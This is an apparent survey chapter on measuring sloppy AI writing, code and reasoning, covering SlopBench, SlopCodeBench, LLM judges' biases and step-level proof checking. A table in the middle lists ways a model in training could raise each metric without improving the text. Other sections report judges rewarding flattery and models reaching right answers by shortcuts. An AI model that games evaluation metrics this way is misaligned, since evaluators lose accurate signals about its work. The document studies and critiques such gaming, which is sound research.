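Suppose the limit is 70 words and a model writes nine answers of 60 words and one of 700. The short answers each contribute 0 and the long one contributes 700/70 − 1 = 9, so the mean is 0.9 and the length score is 90. The published formula caps only the mean, so a model that stays within the limit nine times out of ten can still get close to the worst possible score. Capping each answer at 1 before averaging would give a mean of 0.1 and a score of 10.

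DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer was 28% below the limit, but the model wrote three replies of more than 2,100 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. Its length score of 19.2 was the highest of any model, and capping each answer would have reduced it to 8.3. Every model's median answer was within the limit, and an answer padded right up to the limit scores 0, so the axis mostly measures rare, very long answers and is a poor measure of habitual padding.

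If six of ten answers to a task begin with the same five words, the score for openings is (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.556, or about 56. The formula subtracts 0.1, the share each opening has when all ten differ, so that ten different openings score 0. Someone who reads only one of the ten answers can't notice the repetition. In emails, the repeated opening was often just a greeting to the named recipient, but removing greetings and headings barely changed the order of the models.

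On SlopBench's rhythm axis, a model scores 25 if its paragraph lengths have a spread of 15 words, compared with 20 for people. The axis separates models only in email. Every model scores 0 in chat because human chat messages vary so little in paragraph length. The human essays and social posts have no paragraph breaks, so SlopBench drops the axis for both and increases the other weights to compensate.

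The list of stock expressions has 16 scored entries, such as "reach out", "delve" and the em dash. A model scores 50 for an expression it uses twice as often as people do, and 100 for one it uses three times as often. If the expression never appears in the human texts, any use scores 50. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did, so these well-known signs of machine writing no longer distinguish most of the models from people.

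Every model used far more em dashes than people did, but the human texts are old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, whose writers may have typed hyphens instead.

### SlopBench's ranking and its three failed checks

Roongta and colleagues resampled the tasks 500 times and recalculated the ranking each time to see how much it depended on the choice of tasks. The table gives the range that contained each model's rank in 95% of the resamples, where rank 1 is the sloppiest. The rhythm column is the average of the email score and the chat score, which is automatically zero.

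| Model | Score | Rank range | Length | Openings | Rhythm | Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 1 | 4.7 | 91.2 | 6.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 2–3 | 17.8 | 65.8 | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.8 | 3–6 | 6.3 | 68.6 | 15.0 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8 | 3–8 | 8.9 | 63.5 | 10.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7 | 3–8 | 2.7 | 72.3 | 13.7 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 3–8 | 4.5 | 68.4 | 12.5 | 34.0 |
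| GLM 5.2 | 31.2 | 4–9 | 16.8 | 50.0 | 5.5 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.5 | 4–9 | 12.9 | 57.5 | 6.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 28.7 | 8–11 | 11.4 | 47.3 | 9.5 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.8 | 9–12 | 16.3 | 41.8 | 10.0 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.8 | 9–12 | 3.6 | 56.3 | 18.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 12–16 | 5.7 | 45.9 | 11.4 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3 | 12–17 | 11.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 36.4 |
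| Grok 4.5 | 24.1 | 13–17 | 3.2 | 44.8 | 9.7 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 8–18 | 19.2 | 24.8 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.1 | 13–18 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 6.5 | 41.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.1 | 12–18 | 9.4 | 39.9 | 18.0 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 16–18 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 12.6 | 35.5 |

Only Mistral Large has a definite rank. With 500 random sets of weights, it came out sloppiest in 97% of cases and Kimi K2.6 came out cleanest in 58%, and the full order never stayed the same. Length has the largest weight, but openings affect the order most because their scores range over 66 points, while each of the other axes covers about 17. Rank also depends on the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score of any model on workplace chat (13.5) and the second worst on social posts (40.4).

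Roongta and colleagues then compared the ranking with votes from visitors to their website, who saw two answers to the same task and picked the sloppier one. The votes did not support the ranking. If the two methods agreed, models with high SlopBench scores would have low crowd ratings, but the rank correlation was only −0.07. Its 95% interval, from −0.52 to 0.41, is compatible with moderate agreement or moderate disagreement.

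Each model had only 142 to 181 recorded comparisons. The researchers simulated votes on 18 equally sloppy models, and 90% of the simulated ratings fell between 1424 and 1577. So did 15 of the 18 real ratings. More votes alone wouldn't reduce this noise, because the site uses Elo ratings, which keep moving by a similar amount after each vote. The researchers recommend fitting a Bradley–Terry model to about 4,500 balanced comparisons instead. The company's public leaderboard gives crowd ratings a 40% weight and ranks Gemini 3.5 Flash as the sloppiest model, while the paper ranks it tenth.

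They also tried an AI detector, Pangram, on 18 texts from six of the models. It correctly rated every text 100% AI-generated, so its scores couldn't be used for ranking.

The last check was lexical diversity, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. The researchers had considered low diversity a possible sign of slop, but all 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. Differences in length may explain some of this, but in email, where the lengths were similar, the models still scored between 107 and 150, compared with 101.5 for people. Unlike the votes and the detector, which were uninformative, this result contradicts the common belief that AI writing has a poor vocabulary.

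Shaib and colleagues had a similar problem with automatic metrics, which were poor predictors of their editors' verdicts.

### Counting sloppiness in code

Code can have filler too, such as duplicated blocks, needless checks and extra layers of abstraction. Passing tests doesn't rule these out, because tests check what the program does. Two copies of the same block can pass as easily as one shared function, but a programmer who later changes one copy has to remember to change the other.

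*If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), a blog post from the software company Earendil, recommends measuring the change in the number of lines of code. Sebastian found this surprisingly effective but expects it to stop working if anyone optimises for it. The post gives no figures for this measure.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence. It is a benchmark for coding agents (models that write and edit programs on their own), with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent must extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without seeing the tests.

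Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 40 duplicated lines and 50 lines that match a pattern, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200 = 0.40.

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which increases with each decision such as an "if". A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 18 and nine 25-line functions, each with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 18 × 10 = 180, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, also 180 in total, so erosion is 0.5.

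Verbosity averaged 0.44 for agents running on 15 models, all older than the newest in SlopBench, and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, a function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It repeated nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options, and the agent never moved the shared code into a separate function.

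Some of the gap in verbosity may come from the measure itself, because the researchers based its patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. That wouldn't explain the gap in erosion, because the erosion measure doesn't use those patterns.

Instructions that reduced verbosity and erosion did not make programs more correct. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of sloppy habits, verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages where its code passed every test also fell, from 14.8% (29 stages) to 9.2% (18 stages). Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the baseline was the model's best run with the ordinary prompt. With the same instructions, the share fell by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and did not fall for GPT-5.3 Codex.

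### How to improve a count without improving the text

An author, or a model in training, could improve any of these counts with changes that do nothing for the reader.

| Count | Change that improves it |
|---|---|
| Listed words | Rename Elara "Mirelle" |
| "Not X, but Y" | Change "not a storm, but a warning" to "less a storm than a warning" |
| Repetition | Paraphrase the closing summary instead of deleting it |
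| Idea density | Write "The very old, very gray mare has a very, very large nose", which raises it from 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Length | Delete the explanation and keep the compliment |
| Repeated openings | Begin each answer with a different compliment |
| Paragraph rhythm | Merge two paragraphs at random |
| Em dashes | Replace them with commas |
| Lines of code | Put several statements on one line |
| Verbosity of code | Alter one of two duplicated blocks until the program no longer recognises the match |
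| Erosion of code | Cut the function with complexity 18 into two with complexities of 9 and 10, which takes erosion from 0.5 to 0 |

Paech and colleagues showed that training can make a model use listed expressions less often while making its writing much worse. They found places where Gemma 3 12B had started to write one of these expressions and trained it to prefer other continuations. One method they tried was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred continuation more likely relative to a rejected one. With a list of 8,000 expressions, DPO reduced their frequency by 81%, but GPT-5's average score for the writing fell from 67.8 to 54.6 out of 100, and vocabulary became 26% less diverse.

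The researchers' own method limits how far training can change the model's other preferences. It removed 83% of the listed expressions and left the writing score at 67.5. In a separate test, they loosened one of those limits, so that training kept pushing the model toward the alternatives after it preferred them. This removed 98% of the expressions, so an evaluator who counted only those would have chosen this model, even though its writing score fell to 19.6.

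Even when training did no damage, removing the expressions barely helped. Gemma's best result with the researchers' method came from a list of 2,000 expressions. Reducing their use by 92% raised the writing score from 67.8 to 68.9. Either the expressions did little harm to these stories or GPT-5's scores didn't reflect the improvement. The researchers had no human ratings that could show which explanation was right.

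## Language models as judges of reasoning and writing

Paech and colleagues had GPT-5 score their stories because a count of stock expressions can't show whether a story is good. A model judge responds to meaning as well as wording, so it can in principle detect that a plum sauce contains only apples, or that a short answer states a false rule. It is also cheap to use. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (*Filtered Reasoning Score*, 2026) paid about $12 to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade 13,500 reasoning traces. But a judge has no word list or formula to inspect, so researchers have to find out by experiment what raises its scores.

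### From prompt to score

A model judge's prompt contains the task, one or more outputs and grading instructions. Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect its judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a judge predicts which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Without a rubric, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 46% of pairs. With the rubric the researchers had used, it agreed on 60%. Claude Opus 5 improved less, from 46% to 51%.

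Adding examples of the researchers' earlier preferences to the rubric raised Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66%, but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. The judges' written justifications often relied on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

A judge can grade outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs. With separate grades, an evaluator can add new outputs later without regrading the old ones. Comparisons suit qualities that are easier to rank than to score, but the number needed grows quickly. Ranking 38 items by comparing every pair takes 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 comparisons. The format made little difference for Fable 5, which scored 60% on comparisons and 58% when it graded each proposal separately.

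Judges comparing two outputs also tend to favour one because of its position. Swapping the two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Evaluators therefore usually run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 57.5%, and A wins narrowly. Averaging cancels the preference for a position, but the result can still be inaccurate if the judge is unsure. In TASTE, the models most sensitive to order agreed least with the researchers, even after averaging.

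The evaluator then combines the verdicts, either by averaging separate grades or by using a rating system such as Elo for comparisons. In *TastyBench* (2025), Mahajan and colleagues turned a judge's pairwise choices into an Elo ranking of 38 reinforcement learning papers, then compared the ranking with how quickly each paper had gathered citations. Citations are a proxy too, since a paper can be popular without being well reasoned.

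People validate a judge by grading a sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's scores. Pathak and colleagues had ten people label 500 samples, and the judge came within one point of them on a five-point scale 78% of the time. Two graders choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations), so the rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge and the people put the traces in a similar order.

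Validation on one kind of text doesn't carry over to another. A judge that agrees with people about short reasoning problems may still be unable to find slop in news articles. GPT-5 missed most of the slop that Shaib and colleagues' editors had marked in such articles.

### Grading only the most confident traces

Pathak and colleagues designed the Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) to separate models that get about the same number of answers right. The judge receives the question, the model's whole response, the correct answer and a rubric. It gives a grade from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

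- faithfulness, meaning that the trace is consistent with itself and takes no hidden shortcuts
- coherence, meaning that the steps follow logically
- utility, meaning that each step helps to solve the problem and its calculations are correct
- factuality, meaning that the trace sticks to the facts of the problem

These are based on Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, but some of the terms have different meanings here. "Factuality" is close to groundedness. A judge assesses "faithfulness" by reading the trace, so a high grade doesn't prove that the trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

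Each grade *s* becomes (*s* − 1) / 4, and the reasoning score is the average of the four results. Grades of 5, 5, 4 and 2 give (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.75.

FRS covers only a model's most confident traces, because systems that sample several traces for a problem often keep the one in which the model is most confident. The researchers sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. They defined a trace's confidence as the average probability of the least likely 10% of its tokens, because many of the other tokens are easy to predict whether the argument is good or bad. For each model and benchmark, they pooled the traces, took the most confident tenth and had the judge grade 50 of them.

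The table gives accuracy and FRS, both out of 100 and averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | FRS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.2 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.8 | 76.3 |
| Phi-4 | 62.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4 | 73.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3 | 63.1 |
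| Gemma-7B | 24.8 | 26.3 |

The larger DeepSeek model and Phi-4-Reasoning differ by less than one point in accuracy but by almost 19 points in FRS. On the MATH500 benchmark, the same DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Math each got 63.6% of the answers right, but their FRS differed by 16.5 points.

Filler accounts for some of these gaps. Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces often contained a short, correct solution followed by repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the confidence figure and pushes repetitive traces into the top tenth. The model averaged 81.5 over its most confident half but only 69.7 over its most confident tenth. A low FRS can therefore mean that a model reasons badly or that it reasons well but then repeats itself, and a developer would fix these faults differently.

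The smaller DeepSeek model's second place also needs careful interpretation. Its highest-confidence traces were well argued, but most of its answers were wrong.

Pathak and colleagues point out that among 34 pairs of models within five points of each other on accuracy, FRS produced a wider gap in 28. Much of this would happen with any second measure, even a noisy one, because the researchers picked pairs with a small gap in accuracy. Their control, which grades traces without the confidence filter, is more informative. For pairs within three points on accuracy, the control widened the average gap about fourfold and FRS widened it 7.4-fold, so the filter does contribute some of the widening.

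FRS also predicted whether a model's most confident trace would be better reasoned than a random one, with a correlation of 0.49. Some of that correlation arises because FRS and the outcome are both calculated partly from the same kind of grades for confident traces. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the outcome instead of GPT-4o-mini, the correlation fell to 0.37, which suggests that part of the original correlation was specific to GPT-4o-mini's grading.

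### Four grades, about two signals

Across the graded traces, faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factuality correlated less with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. The judge's four grades therefore provide about two distinct pieces of information, one about the logic of the trace and one about its grounding in the problem.

Averaging the four grades gives logic three quarters of the weight. A trace with perfect logic that invents a fact about the problem could get 5, 5, 5 and 1, for a score of 0.75. A trace that gets four 4s has the same score, although a reader would probably worry more about the invented fact.

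The three grades may move together because traces with one logical fault usually have others. Or the judge may be giving a single overall judgment as all three grades, perhaps influenced by whether the final answer matches the correct one it was shown. Correlations can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the judge on traces with planted faults could. If someone deletes a middle step from a sound proof, a judge that grades the dimensions separately should lower the coherence grade much more than the other two.

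Of the three dimensions, only utility should fall when a trace contains sound but useless steps. But utility rises and falls with the other two, so the score is also unlikely to distinguish filler from other faults.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a trace. Over all the traces, its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the judge's, compared with 0.78 among confident traces. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the useful signal comes from the filter. But the 0.15 correlation also means that at least one of the two methods measured reasoning quality poorly on ordinary traces.

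### Lists, flattery and vague claims

Researchers can find out what judges reward by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compared these two rewrites, so both versions came from the same model and neither had an advantage in polish.

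The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. They tested four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They report skew, which is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

| Feature | The exaggerated version | Findings |
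|---|---|---|
| Length | uses more words | models preferred it 60.1% of the time |
| Structure | turns prose into a list | models preferred it 89.5% of the time; reward models' miscalibration was about 15% |
| Jargon | uses needless technical terms | reward models' miscalibration was above 50% |
| Sycophancy | flatters and agrees with the user | judges preferred it about 75–85% of the time, people about 50% |
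| Vagueness | makes many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | reward models' miscalibration was above 50% |

In the row for structure, the models nearly always picked the list, but so did people, and the two rarely disagreed, so skew alone isn't evidence of bias. The disagreement was much more serious for jargon and vagueness. On jargon, the reward models in the study disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over all five features.

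The figure for length is harder to interpret as a preference for filler. In the printed example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one is wordy, but it also adds a recommended duration and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers would want those details, and they may be why a judge picks the long answer. A cleaner test would add only a compliment and a closing summary to the short answer.

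Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. The reward models seem to have exaggerated tendencies like these. On the rewritten pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score that answer higher (+0.36).

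The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as the worse one. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, changed little. Miscalibration fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two measures can differ because skew measures how often the exaggerated version is preferred, not in which pairs. If people prefer the vaguer answer in 30 pairs out of 100 and a model prefers it in a different 30, the rates match, yet the model disagrees with people on 60 pairs. After this training, the reward models overvalued the five features less often but were still poor at predicting when people would like them.

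All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Evaluators noticed the preference for length early on. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the model wins. A developer could raise this win rate by making answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues corrected for it with a logistic regression, which, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

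log-odds of a win = *model* + *instruction* + *b* × (difference in length)

The coefficient *b* measures how strongly a difference in length affects the judge's preference. After fitting the equation, the evaluator sets the difference in length to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model wins 70% of the time on some instruction, which is log-odds of 0.85, and the extra length of its answers contributes 0.60 of that. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.25, and the win rate falls to 56%.

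The correction made the benchmark harder to game. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

But the regression accounts only for an answer's length, not for whether the extra words are padding or a needed explanation, so a model that wins because its answers are more complete may lose some of the credit. It also doesn't penalize padding, lists, jargon or flattery that leave the length unchanged. For example, an answer can replace a useful sentence with a compliment of the same length without penalty. The correction applies to a model's win rate over many answers, so it doesn't change the judge's verdict on any single one. A developer who used the uncorrected judge as a reward in training would still be rewarding length.

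### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no simple reference answer, so TASTE tests judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in reply to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers graded them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades.

At first, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussions revealed that in 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the two disagreed about matters such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they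 estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of them.

The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Luck matters with so few pairs, because guessing has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. If 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, the luckiest would typically get about 60% right.

According to the LessWrong post *TASTE*, Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and by subtraction Fable 5 got only about 4 right, where guessing would have given 9. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' justifications suggest that this drove their choice in 42% of these pairs, compared with 5% of the others. Hiding the question raised the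 models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 probably had some ability to judge proposals, and a consistent bias hid much of it.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that the researchers could talk to each other before settling on their grades, while the models could not. The reply accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had the time or resources to form a considered opinion.

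Expert opinion is also only one standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by its results. Models planned experiments on eight AI research problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score depended on what the experiments achieved. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the TASTE result, because planning experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals and the TASTE study didn't include Opus 5.5. But the two results do show that validating a judge only against experts is risky, because a judge that agrees with the experts will repeat any mistakes they make about which research will work.

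### How well the usual remedies work

Some models judge better when they reason before answering. With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% on TASTE's comparisons and from 46% to 58% when it graded proposals separately. It was the only one of five models to improve in both formats. Even at the highest effort, the same excessive attention to the question still caused some of its errors.

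A reference answer lets a judge catch a wrong result even when the judge couldn't have solved the problem itself. It may also make the judge too lenient toward bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. In the leap-year example, a reference that contains only the word "No" matches both the sound and the unsound answer, while one that includes the full rule would expose the false step. Pathak and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer in all their main experiments, so we can't tell from those results how much the reference helped.

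Some evaluators require judges to quote the passage behind each criticism. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the text, which rules out invented quotations, but not that the passage is faulty. The closest evidence comes from Shaib and colleagues, who asked GPT-5 to highlight faulty passages and found that most of what it marked was text the editors had left alone.

Averaging the grades of several judges reduces errors that differ between judges. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* judges has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.5, three judges cut the variance by a third, and a hundred cut it by just under half. Judges from different companies may work better than several from one company. GPT-4o-mini's grades for reasoning traces were within one point of GPT-4o's 82% of the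 time and of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 75% of the time, a small difference.

A panel can't remove a bias that all its members have, and adding more judges with the same bias only makes its errors more consistent. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested came from three companies, and together they still preferred flattery far more often than people did. Researchers at Meta have also found that model judges prefer machine-written sections of research papers.

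## Testing the reasoning itself: located errors, checked proofs and use by other models

A model judge's overall grade for a reasoning trace is hard to dispute, but anyone who knows the subject can check a claim that a specific step is false. Researchers have also used computers to verify whole proofs and given traces to weaker models to see whether those models could use them.

### Marking the first false step

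*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large tests of this kind. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and a checker has to do the same.

One problem is to find the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. It then applies cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos (−28°). Its next step, cos (−28°) = cos 28°, is true but depends on a false result. Experts could disagree about whether to mark that step wrong, so the task in ProcessBench is to find only the first error.

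Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, one or two more annotators joined, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the remaining errors are probably clearer than typical ones.

Many solutions with the right final answer still contained a false step:

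| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 51.8% |

The last figure is 259 of 500 solutions. All the solutions came from 2024 open models, and the annotators also counted a step as wrong if it lacked a necessary justification.

### Right answers from newer models

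Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but the argument depended on that step in only two. In the other 22, the false step was in a line of thought that the model repaired or abandoned (8), a side claim (7), or a calculation that didn't affect the answer (7).

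In one of the two serious cases, the question was which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The answer was right, but the reason was wrong. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

The 16% isn't directly comparable with ProcessBench's figures, because the subject is different and Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error. Their breakdown is more informative, because it shows that a score penalising any false step would mark down all 24 solutions, although 22 of them had an adequate argument for the answer.

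In formal logic, a program can decide exactly whether each step follows. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) applied such a check to a model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers, and reports that 94.6% of the steps in 1,768 correct traces were logically entailed. With about 50 steps per trace, the average trace had nearly three unsupported steps, but in 89.4% of traces the earlier steps established the answer. Rewarding only answers can therefore produce mostly valid reasoning, at least on problems like these.

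A solution can also contain only true steps and still skip the work that the question was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution hacking. For instance, a model might check a formula for a few cases and then assert it for all cases. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to develop a panel of three model judges, which examined 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The share of correct answers that the panel flagged was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.2%) and highest for the older GPT-4.1 (44.1%).

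Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel's missed shortcuts outnumbered its false alarms in the expert-labelled sample. Whether they are lower bounds depends on how common shortcuts are. The panel found 61% of the experts' shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. If the true rate is *r*, it would flag a fraction 0.61*r* + 0.17(1 − *r*) of solutions, which is more than *r* whenever *r* is below about 30%. Ten of the eleven models have figures under 30%, so the panel may have overstated the problem for them. However, it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate must be lower on some problems.

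Some of these shortcuts are also sound. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Because a number has only one prime factorisation, the match proves the answer correct. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it replaces the number theory they expected. Their measure helps determine whether a benchmark tests the intended skill, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid.

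### How well models find errors

Expert checking is slow, so evaluators want models to do it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check harder material than ProcessBench's. It used 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 when it had to find the first error in these solutions. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7.

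Each score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on sound solutions (*a*) and its accuracy on faulty ones (*b*), which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A checker that accepts everything therefore scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, although the ordinary average of its two accuracies was 49.4. Those figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones.

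In a long proof, the first error may be a slip of notation, while a later one ruins the argument. So for *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read each of 888 model-written proofs to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. The main score gives credit for a checker's explanation as well as its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest among general models, at 65.1, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.9. Scores based on the verdict alone were 9 points higher on average, because checkers sometimes rejected a bad proof for the wrong reason.

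Most models were too lenient. On verdicts alone, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and sometimes too strict. Nearly all the valid proofs it rejected had only harmless omissions or unusual notation.

Kong and colleagues then trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it scored 82.1 for verdicts, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The extra runs raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, which suggests that the runs tended to miss the same flaws. If the runs were independent and each caught a flaw 40% of the time, eight runs would catch it 98% of the time.

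*TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports more than 90% agreement between its automatic checker and experts on proofs in theoretical computer science. Agreement isn't comparable with a harmonic mean, because a checker that accepted every proof would also reach 90% if nine in ten were valid. Unfamiliar material is harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that models used as checkers could wrongly accept false mathematics in a rigorous-looking format, though its collection had only 21 proofs. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the task of finding the first error to science and logic.

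The reliability of human labels limits all these scores. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

Yeadon and colleagues also measured how much checkers rely on a reference answer, which Pathak and colleagues had given their judge. Eight models checked the 237 physics solutions, and putting the correct answer in the prompt raised their average accuracy from 64% to 80%, with faulty and clean solutions weighted equally. But a rule that compares only the final answers would score 89%, because it would catch the 83 faulty solutions with wrong answers (78% of the 107 faulty ones) and pass every clean one. Giving the models the answer had no detectable benefit on the other 24 faulty solutions, which had a false step but the right answer.

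Next, the researchers gave seven of the models a false answer and labelled it correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's own answer, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. Claude Fable 5, the best checker without an answer, flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer and 19% when given the false one. When the false answer contradicted a clean solution, the models flagged the solution 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a step inside the argument.

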